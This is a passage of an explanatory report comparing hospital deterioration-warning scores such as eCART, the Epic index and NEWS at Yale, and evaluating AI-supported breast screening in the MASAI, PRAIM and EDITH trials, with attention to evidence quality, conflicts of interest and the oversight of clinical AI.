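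Three of the scores are simple enough to work out by hand: the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). NEWS, the best known, gives points for abnormal vital signs. A patient with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 94% (1), a pulse of 95 (1) and a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) scores 5. If she also needs extra oxygen (2), she scores 7. A score of 5 typically prompts closer monitoring and a score of 7 an urgent review (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*).

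The remaining three are commercial products. The Rothman Index combines 26 variables. The Epic index is the most widely available score of its kind, but Epic has not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed and validated the model. AgileMD's eCART is a gradient-boosted tree model, like version 2 of the sepsis model, with 97 inputs. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained the current version on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois. Two of its most important inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure over the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores use.

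Each score has its own scale, so the researchers used NEWS as the reference for setting alert thresholds. For moderate-risk alerts, they chose the threshold at which each score's sensitivity came closest to that of a NEWS of 5. For high-risk alerts, they matched each score's specificity to that of a NEWS of 7. The last three columns below describe the high-risk alerts.

| Score | AUROC | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients flagged beforehand | Median lead time |
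|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 46,682 | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 50,512 | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 64.9% | 5 hours |

eCART came first at every campus. At the moderate-risk threshold, it flagged 304 more deteriorating patients than the Epic index and 47,710 fewer patients in total, which spares staff about 28 alerted patients a day across the seven campuses. Edelson and colleagues were more surprised that NEWS, a free score that needs no computer, did better than the Epic index and slightly better than the Rothman Index.

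Performance varied widely between hospitals, which the averages do not show. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.814 at the largest campus but only 0.727 at one of the smallest, where the patients were older. A small hospital that relied on a large one's results would have expected the index to perform better than it did.

### What the lead times measure

The table's median lead times, which measure how long before deterioration a score warned staff, count each missed patient as zero. The Epic index missed 46.3% of deteriorating patients at this threshold, so nearly half of its lead times were zero and its overall median was only an hour. The published quartiles imply that the median among the patients it did flag was just under 39 hours. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the patients, so its overall median was zero.

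The results also depend on the thresholds. At the high-risk threshold, the Epic index flagged 8,686 fewer patients than eCART, which partly explains why it missed more. At the moderate-risk threshold, the Epic index's median lead time was 31 hours, the same as for NEWS and longer than eCART's 22 hours.

A long lead time isn't always useful, either, because an alert three days before a patient moves to intensive care may be unrelated to the later problem. In Churpek and colleagues' validation at 21 hospitals, eCART's median lead time at the high-risk threshold was 5 hours. Yale's chief quality officer, Deborah Rhodes, has since said the average in practice is about four hours. Those figures are a safer guide for other hospitals than 11 hours.

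### How independent the comparison was

Dana Edelson, the paper's first author, co-founded a company that supplied one of the six algorithms, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*. The paper lists AgileMD among its authors' affiliations. Four of its nine authors, including Edelson, Matthew Churpek and Rhodes, also co-wrote the paper on eCART's development.

The comparison was therefore an external review of the Epic and Rothman indices, but not of eCART. Some features of the design reduce the risk of bias. The researchers chose five of the six scores in advance and reported all six, and Yale's hospitals had supplied none of eCART's training data.

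The comparison also favoured eCART in other ways. The main outcome, intensive care or death within 24 hours, is what eCART learned to predict. But eCART also came first for death alone, so the choice of outcome does not explain its whole lead. The researchers calculated its scores afterwards from stored records, in which staff may have corrected errors or backdated vital signs. Churpek and colleagues measured the effect of using stored records on 162,335 stays elsewhere and found an AUROC of 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 in real time. That difference of 0.008 is much smaller than eCART's lead of 0.066 over NEWS.

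Clinicians at Yale could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study. If a high score led a doctor to treat a patient who then recovered on the ward, the analysis counted that useful warning as a false alarm. At four campuses, nurses on the rapid response teams, which bring critical care staff to the bedside, received mobile alerts. NEWS outperformed the Epic index by 0.012 to 0.031 at those four campuses and by 0.012 to 0.057 at the other three, so the alerts probably made little difference to the comparison.

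AgileMD doesn't sell NEWS, so the company had less to gain from a good result for NEWS. But NEWS may not outperform the Epic index everywhere. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University.

### The switch to eCART

Yale chose eCART well before the comparison appeared in print in October 2024. Yale New Haven Health's staff notice, *New tool will help clinical staff intervene earlier when a patient’s condition worsens*, announced that eCART would replace both older scores, starting at Yale New Haven Hospital in January 2024 and reaching the other hospitals over the spring (Yale New Haven Health, 2024). AgileMD announced that the FDA had cleared eCART in June, about five months after the rollout began. The Rothman Index already had clearance, but the Epic index did not.

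At the same time, the hospitals changed how staff respond to alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients* describes a fixed sequence of steps for nurses, who recheck the patient's vital signs and then call the rapid response team if necessary. Each ward receives a weekly report on how quickly its staff respond and whether they complete the steps. Even the largest hospital usually has no more than 20 to 30 flagged patients at a time. Rhodes said nurses had embraced the system because it helped them focus on the patients who most needed attention. She called the tool "only step one" and credited the processes around it with much of the result.

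### The claimed 13% fall in deaths

In the same article, the health system reports that mortality fell by 13% in relative terms, or 1.2 percentage points, after eCART went live. Rhodes said that Yale had the data to show it was saving lives, but the article gives no number of deaths, comparison dates or margin of error.

It also doesn't specify which patients' mortality fell. A drop of 1.2 points can equal 13% only if the starting rate was about 9.2% (1.2/0.13), but 2.1% of all the patients in the six-score comparison died, so the claim must cover a sicker group. That group could be the patients who crossed eCART's moderate-risk threshold, who made up 20.3% of the comparison. If 90% of the deaths occurred among them, their mortality was about 9.3%, close to the 9.2% above. Spread over all ward patients, the fall would then be about 0.24 points, from 2.1% to just under 1.9%.

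Suppose the figure is correct. Comparing deaths before and after January 2024 still cannot show what caused the fall, because several things changed:

- The new model flagged different patients.
- Nurses had a fixed set of steps to follow, and managers tracked how fast they followed them. The same steps might have worked just as well with NEWS.
- The patients may have been different. If the "before" period included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

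Christopher Winslow, Edelson and colleagues ran an earlier version of eCART silently for ten months and then live for another ten, and deaths fell significantly among high-risk patients. But *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration* notes that deaths also fell among patients who had triggered no alerts. The alerts can hardly have caused the second decline directly, but staff training, new routines or greater attention to deterioration in general could have lowered deaths in both groups.

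A registered trial, NCT05893420, should provide better evidence. According to Syfrah (2023), which reproduces the registry entry, it covers Yale and health systems in Florida and Wisconsin, and it should finish collecting data on 31 December 2026. eCART runs silently in the control hospitals, which allows researchers to identify comparable high-risk patients there. The analysis is a difference in differences:

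effect = (change in mortality at eCART hospitals) − (change in mortality at control hospitals)

If mortality among flagged patients fell from 9.2% to 8.0% at eCART hospitals and from 9.1% to 8.4% at control hospitals, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, less than half of the 1.2-point drop at the eCART hospitals. This method removes trends that all the hospitals share. Because the hospitals weren't assigned at random, the estimate could still reflect a change that happened only at those that adopted eCART, such as a new head of critical care. It also combines the effects of the model and the new response steps. Separating them would require a trial in which some hospitals used the same steps with NEWS.

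The trial is not external either. It has an industry sponsor, Edelson chairs it on behalf of AgileMD, and the investigators do not plan to share individual patients' data. Its registered start date, 31 December 2024, is almost a year after Yale began using eCART, so it is unclear how the analysis will treat that first year.

### Epic's reply and the Stanford study

Epic responded to the comparison in an email quoted in *Epic deterioration index falls short* (Becker's Hospital Review). The company cited three health systems with better results and added that its customers were free to use whichever model worked best for them.

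At Vanderbilt, the Epic index was better than MEWS and NEWS at predicting deterioration three and six hours ahead. Edelson and colleagues note that the Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. If staff made those calls partly because the Epic score was high, the score helped cause the events it was supposed to predict.

Epic also said that its index had helped save an estimated 100 lives at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, where mortality among patients transferred to intensive care fell by nearly 30% within six months. The mortality figure could mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose 100 ward patients go to intensive care and 20 die. An alert then leads doctors to transfer another 60 patients who are less ill, 3 of whom die, as they would have on the ward. Mortality among transferred patients falls from 20% to 14.4% (23/160), a relative drop of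 28%, although the alert has saved no lives.

The Stanford study is the strongest evidence in favor of Epic's score. Staff there received an alert when a patient's score crossed 65. In a 2024 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Robert Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above that threshold with patients just below it. Someone who scores 66 is almost as ill as someone who scores 64, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Patients just above it were about 10 percentage points less likely to have an escalation of care (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest). The confidence interval was wide, from about 1 to 20 points.

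This result is compatible with Yale's because the Yale comparison measured how well scores rank patients, while the Stanford study measured what happened when staff acted on one of them. A hospital can get some benefit from a mediocre score if its staff respond well, as MetroHealth apparently did with the first Epic sepsis model. But the Stanford estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and Edelson and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 65 would have picked up just 30% of deteriorations at Yale. Fewer escalations are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that patients stopped needing intensive care or that they needed it and didn't get it.

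### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

In Northern California, the large insurer and hospital operator Kaiser Permanente instead uses a programme called Advance Alert Monitor, which sends alerts to specially trained nurses who work away from the hospital. They read the patient's record and contact the rapid response team on site if they think something is wrong, so ward staff don't have to deal with every false alarm. The remote nurses cannot see the patient, but they review alerts from many hospitals, so they may notice when the model keeps making the same mistake.

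Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019, so researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients at hospitals still waiting for the programme who would have triggered one. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that patients at hospitals with the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%).

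A general improvement in hospital care over those years would also have reached the hospitals still waiting for the programme, so it is a less likely explanation than in a simple before-and-after study. However, the study was not randomised, and Kaiser's own researchers developed and evaluated the model. Edelson and colleagues also point out that the study did not show an improvement in the process of care, so it is unclear how the programme prevented deaths.

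Kaiser's model was a logistic regression, a simpler method than eCART's, but its mortality result is better supported than Yale's because of how Kaiser introduced the programme and measured its effect. Evidence on warning scores in general is weaker. Pospíšil and colleagues reviewed 21 systematic reviews and found mixed results on mortality, mostly from non-randomised studies.

### How many patients a fair test needs

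Suppose a new score would reduce mortality among all ward patients from 2.0% to 1.8%, close to the fall that Yale's claim seems to imply. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates:

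n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000

Two groups of that size add up to about 146,000 patients, nearly two years of admissions to all seven Yale campuses. That would be manageable if a trial could randomise individual patients, but researchers usually have to randomise whole hospitals because nurses who learn a new routine for one patient will use it for the next.

Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in deaths due to differences between hospitals. Mortality at the seven Yale campuses ranged from 1.7% to 3.0%, which implies a ρ of about 0.001. With 10,000 patients per hospital, the multiplier is 11, and each group needs about 800,000 patients at 80 hospitals.

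Researchers can reduce that number by comparing each hospital with its own past, as a staggered rollout does, which removes most of the lasting differences between hospitals. They can also count only high-risk patients. Detecting a drop from 9.2% to 8.0% requires about 8,600 patients per group, or 17,000 in total, before any allowance for clustering. The eCART trial uses both methods and aims for 30,000 patients. But a difference in differences needs about four times the total for the same precision, or 68,000, because it subtracts one uncertain change from another. Unless the target excludes patients from before the rollout, the trial could easily miss an effect as large as the one Yale reports.

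### How many hospitals could do what Yale did

Yale had hundreds of thousands of records and its own research centre. Edelson told KFF Health News that a supercomputer took several days to process the data. In the same article Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Yale's comparison suggests he was too pessimistic about testing accuracy, though Yale had help from the people who built one of the scores.

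Many hospitals check their models much less thoroughly than Yale New Haven did. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals in a national sample monitored their tools after introducing them, and most of those had no continuous check for declining performance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of imaging tools. These surveys rely on hospitals' own descriptions, so a hospital that answered "yes" could have run a study like Yale's or only looked briefly at the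 vendor's dashboard.

Money explains only part of the variation. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research on large teaching hospitals. Some had thorough procedures, while others left decisions to one person and had no consistent requirements for evaluation. The researchers also found that the companies that sell record systems significantly influenced governance.

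In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance for hospitals that use AI. It recommends committees with members from several disciplines, local validation, and continued monitoring for errors and bias, with more frequent checks on riskier tools. It also recommends telling patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care. The guidance is voluntary so far, but hospitals generally depend on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, so the Joint Commission could put strong pressure on them by making the guidance a condition of accreditation.

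I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, thinks the recommendations are good but too expensive for many hospitals. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, he says staff at major health systems estimate that properly vetting one complex algorithm and its introduction costs $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and Cohen fears that many would have to give up AI, including some that need it most because they lack specialists. He would prefer more central testing and sharing of results.

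Small hospitals also have too few patients to compare scores precisely. One of Yale's smaller campuses had 10,130 stays in the comparison, or about 2,200 a year, of which perhaps 100 would end in deterioration. If a score flagged half of those 100 patients, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 10 percentage points either way. A hospital that size can discover in a year that a score is failing badly, but it can't reliably choose between two decent ones. Yet the Epic index did much worse at a small Yale campus than at the largest, so small hospitals can't assume that a large hospital's figures apply to them. A sensible compromise would be for a central body to compare the products and for each hospital to run its chosen score silently for a few months before clinicians use it.

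### Clinicians' part after launch

A one-time comparison also goes out of date. KFF Health News describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life care. During the pandemic, it became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths and failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one. The hospital discovered this in a routine check that many other hospitals do not carry out.

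Clinicians seem to have little formal part in such checks. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a study that doesn't mention oversight may have ended at launch. Still, other reviews found similar gaps. Evans (2026) found no framework that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring tools once they were on the market. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring but offered little mature evidence from systems in routine use.

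Yale does more than most, but its weekly reports measure how well nurses respond to eCART, not how well it identifies deteriorating patients. The hospitals also collect data on the response and outcome for every elevated score, which can reveal false alarms but not missed patients. In the six-score comparison, eCART missed 2,704 deteriorating patients even at the lower threshold, or about 11 a week. By reviewing a sample of such cases each month, ward doctors and nurses could tell the hospital which kinds of patient eCART misses.

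## Breast screening when AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

At Yale, nurses check the patients that software flags. In the Swedish breast screening trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the software's score instead determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The researchers then followed the women to see which cancers screening had missed, so the trial offers unusually direct evidence on what happens when a programme removes a human check.

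### The reading that MASAI removed

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two people read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a tired reader can easily miss a case among hundreds of normal images. In the UK, disagreements go to arbitration by a further reader or a panel. At some UK centres the second reader can see the first one's opinion, so the two readings are not always independent (*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*).

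Double reading also takes a lot of labour. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028.

MASAI used Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, to score each examination from 1 to 10 and mark suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

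The trial therefore removed the second radiologist's reading for every examination that scored below 10, but at least one radiologist still read every woman's scan. The software only supported the decision, so that radiologist could overrule it by recalling a woman with a low score for more tests or by dismissing an area the software had marked. However, the score determined whether a second radiologist read the scan. A lone radiologist who was unsure could presumably ask a colleague, but if she and the software both missed a tumour, nobody else was scheduled to check the scan.

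The reported 44% cut in reading workload suggests that about 88% of examinations had one reader and 12% had two. If a share s of examinations gets two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1 + s readings per examination, compared with 2 under double reading. A 44% cut brings the average down to 1.12, so s is about 0.12.

It is hard to predict whether such a change would help or harm. Suppose 60 women in 10,000 have a cancer that a careful reader could see, and each radiologist independently notices 80% of them. Two radiologists together notice 96%. Suppose also that the software gives 52 of the 60 cancers a score of 10. This is close to the result of a later Norwegian study, in which the trial's version gave that score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. If one radiologist instead of two reads the scans of the other eight, 1.3 more cancers are missed on average (8 × 0.16). To make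 up for this, the software's marks must help radiologists find at least that many extra cancers.

### What happened to 105,915 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

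| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the recall and false-positive rates. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the increase in detection fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists using AI recalled slightly more women, but the false-positive rate was the same, which suggests that many of the extra women recalled had cancer.

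### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the UK, these make up about a quarter of breast cancers among screened women. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards, so no reader could have caught them.

MASAI's main result was the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without:

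ratio = (82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88

95% confidence interval = 0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed, but the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%.

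Standard reading would leave 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. Under AI-supported reading, the confidence interval runs from 114 to 208. MASAI therefore makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. Whether the saved labour would justify up to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women is a value judgement.

Some coverage claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents a 12% reduction in later diagnoses as a finding. That is the trial's best estimate, but with a p value of 0.41 it could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43, compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large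 more than one time in ten.

The interval-cancer rate is closer to a patient outcome than the number of cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise that number by finding harmless tumours, which does not help the women who have them. An interval cancer is one that screening was supposed to catch early but did not, and the woman often finds it herself as a lump. But fewer interval cancers would not necessarily mean fewer deaths, because many women with interval cancers recover and some women die of cancers that screening found.

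MASAI was too small to measure whether AI changes the number of deaths that screening prevents. NHS England estimates that about 2.1 million screenings a year help prevent 1,300 deaths, or 0.6 per 1,000 screenings (NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). At that rate, screening would prevent about 33 deaths in each half of the trial. If AI made screening 10% better at preventing deaths, it would prevent about three more deaths in the AI half.

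### PRAIM, where radiologists chose whether to use AI

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara or their usual viewer without it.

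In PRAIM, two radiologists still read each examination. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist called an examination normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist, who could accept or reject the alert. As usual in Germany, if either reader found an examination suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist, who could overrule them.

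After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists could see the AI's tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This switching moved cancers out of the AI group.

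Suppose the AI has no effect on how radiologists read scans. Of 10,000 examinations, it tags 6,000 as normal, and none of these contains cancer. The other 4,000 contain 60 cancers, which radiologists will find with either viewer. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 70% of the examinations tagged as normal and half of the others.

| | AI viewer | Usual viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,200 examinations, no cancers | 1,800 examinations, no cancers |
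| Not tagged | 2,000 examinations, 30 cancers | 2,000 examinations, 30 cancers |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

The AI appears to cut detection by more than a third, although it had no effect. Comparing only untagged examinations removes the error, since the detection rate is then 15 cancers per 1,000 with either viewer. The bias could also run in the other direction, for instance if the most skilled radiologists prefer the AI viewer.

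Eisemann and colleagues learned of the problem while still collecting data and changed their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations with a similar chance of being in either group, given the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists. Without this weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists recalled clearly more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000 versus 38.4). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

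The researchers checked the model with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment works. The estimate was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias. The paper also lists Vara among its affiliations, so PRAIM was not an external review.

Some of PRAIM's evidence does not rely on comparing the two groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader may have noticed some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

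Those 20 cancers are a rough measure of what a programme would miss if nobody read the normal-tagged images. Eisemann and colleagues simulated that policy and found that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, with 56.7% less reading. But radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a normal-tagged examination, compared with 30 on an untagged one, so they may have missed cancers that a slower reader would have seen.

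### Did AI find cancers that mattered?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman may then have unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites an analysis in which women who took part in organised screening had roughly 20–30% lower breast cancer mortality, but notes that researchers still disagree about the extent of overdiagnosis. AI could increase overdiagnosis by finding more very early cancers.

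MASAI's figures are consistent with this concern. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to 17, but they fell only to 82. Most of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms later than that, or never.

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so the increase could partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431), about two-thirds of the increase the trial reported.

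Supporters reply that the extra cancers seem worth finding. The European panel notes that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and regards this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This is reassuring because debates about overdiagnosis usually focus on in-situ cancers, although some small invasive tumours also grow too slowly to do harm.

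The PRAIM results are less reassuring. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 ductal carcinomas in situ per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, and this difference accounts for more than half of the total increase in cancers detected. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that some of the in situ cancers would otherwise have become invasive, but say that finding out will take two to three years of follow-up.

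The next screening round is a good test of whether AI finds dangerous cancers earlier or mainly finds harmless ones. Earlier detection should mean fewer dangerous cancers in the same women at that round, while finding mainly harmless ones should leave the number about the same.

### One product in one country

MASAI tested version 1.7 of a single product. In the Norwegian data, the newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader with either version. An update can also change how many women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

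Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years and the UK every three years, so a cancer missed in the UK has longer to grow before the next mammogram. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, roughly half the German rate, so the same software may affect recalls differently elsewhere.

PRAIM's results partly address this objection, because it also found more cancers with a different product, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. In Scotland's GEMINI study, cancer detection rose by more than 10%, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. But these studies measured detection, and neither has yet confirmed MASAI's interval-cancer result.

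Other software has performed worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes how three radiologists at a screening unit in Derby, England, found that an AI product had a higher recall rate than their human readers and missed significantly more cancers. A screening programme therefore has to approve particular products and versions rather than AI reading in general.

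MASAI was more independent of the manufacturer than PRAIM, with funding from Swedish cancer charities and public bodies. However, three of its researchers had earlier co-written *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), which lists ScreenPoint Medical among its affiliations. A trial by a team with no such connection would be valuable.

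### How the UK National Screening Committee decides

A hospital can usually decide on its own to switch on a sepsis alert it has bought, but a decision about a national screening programme affects millions of healthy people, most of whom will never have the disease. In the UK, the National Screening Committee (UK NSC), an independent scientific body, recommends whether to make major changes, and the governments of the four UK nations decide.

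The UK NSC often starts with an evidence map, which shows how much research exists and of what kind. If there is enough, it commissions a fuller review, consults the public and issues a recommendation. For AI in mammography, it commissioned a rapid review and held a three-month consultation that closed in August 2021. It emailed 58 stakeholders and received comments from eight. *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (UK NSC, 2021) concluded that the evidence was insufficient in quality and quantity to recommend AI for classifying mammograms.

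*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) calls for prospective studies in real screening programmes. Most studies of old mammograms are biased, because a woman whom only the AI would have flagged never had the follow-up tests that could show whether it was right. Radiologists also read differently in a laboratory experiment than in a clinic. Prospective studies would also show how staff respond to wrong AI output. The committee wants to keep false positives low, and it does not consider sensitivity sufficient without information on interval cancers and the types of cancer found.

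MASAI meets much of that description, but the 2021 conclusion still appears to stand. The original review suggested looking again within one to three years. In March 2026 a health minister told Parliament that no formal assessment of AI in breast screening had been completed (Merron, 2026, *Breast Cancer*). The UK NSC (2026) did not list AI in breast screening among the topics for its June meeting, although it had opened a consultation on AI in diabetic eye screening in May.

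Merron's answer also described AI followed by one radiologist as if it had already replaced two. But according to NHS England's announcement that November, each examination still needs two specialists.

### The EDITH trial

That announcement marked the start of EDITH, a £10 million publicly funded trial led by the universities of Warwick and Cambridge and Cambridge University Hospitals. Cambridge is the first of 30 sites. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, 660,000 women will take part unless they opt out. The researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three methods:

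- Two experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One expert reads it, and AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- AI reads it before anyone else. One expert then reads it if the AI rates cancer as unlikely, and two if it rates cancer as likely.

Disagreements go to arbitration. In the method where AI reads first, every examination with a very high AI score also goes to arbitration. This prevents a lone reader from dismissing the software's strongest warnings, which a radiologist in PRAIM could do. According to the registration, at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That must apply mainly to recalls, because no second person has to look at an image when one expert and the AI agree that it is normal.

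EDITH should also reduce the dependence on one product. Four AI companies are taking part, and each site will use one randomly allocated tool. Every site will use all three methods, so the researchers can compare each product with standard reading at the same site.

The study's main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers want to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Patient representatives helped them set the recall limit. They will analyse these outcomes before they have the interval-cancer data. Recruitment should take about three years, and the last women recruited will then need roughly three years of follow-up, so the full interval-cancer results are unlikely before late 2032.

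Even then, the result may be inconclusive. With 220,000 women per method and Sweden's interval-cancer rates, a ratio of 0.88 would have a confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.02. The UK's longer gap between screenings should produce more interval cancers, which would make the estimate more precise, but assigning whole clinic days at random will slightly reduce precision.

The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the government and screening services will use the trial's results to decide whether to adopt AI. There will be pressure to decide early. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists says more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. The government's February 2025 announcement of EDITH, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast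 cancer launched*, already stated that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test that claim.

### Whether the committee's review helps women

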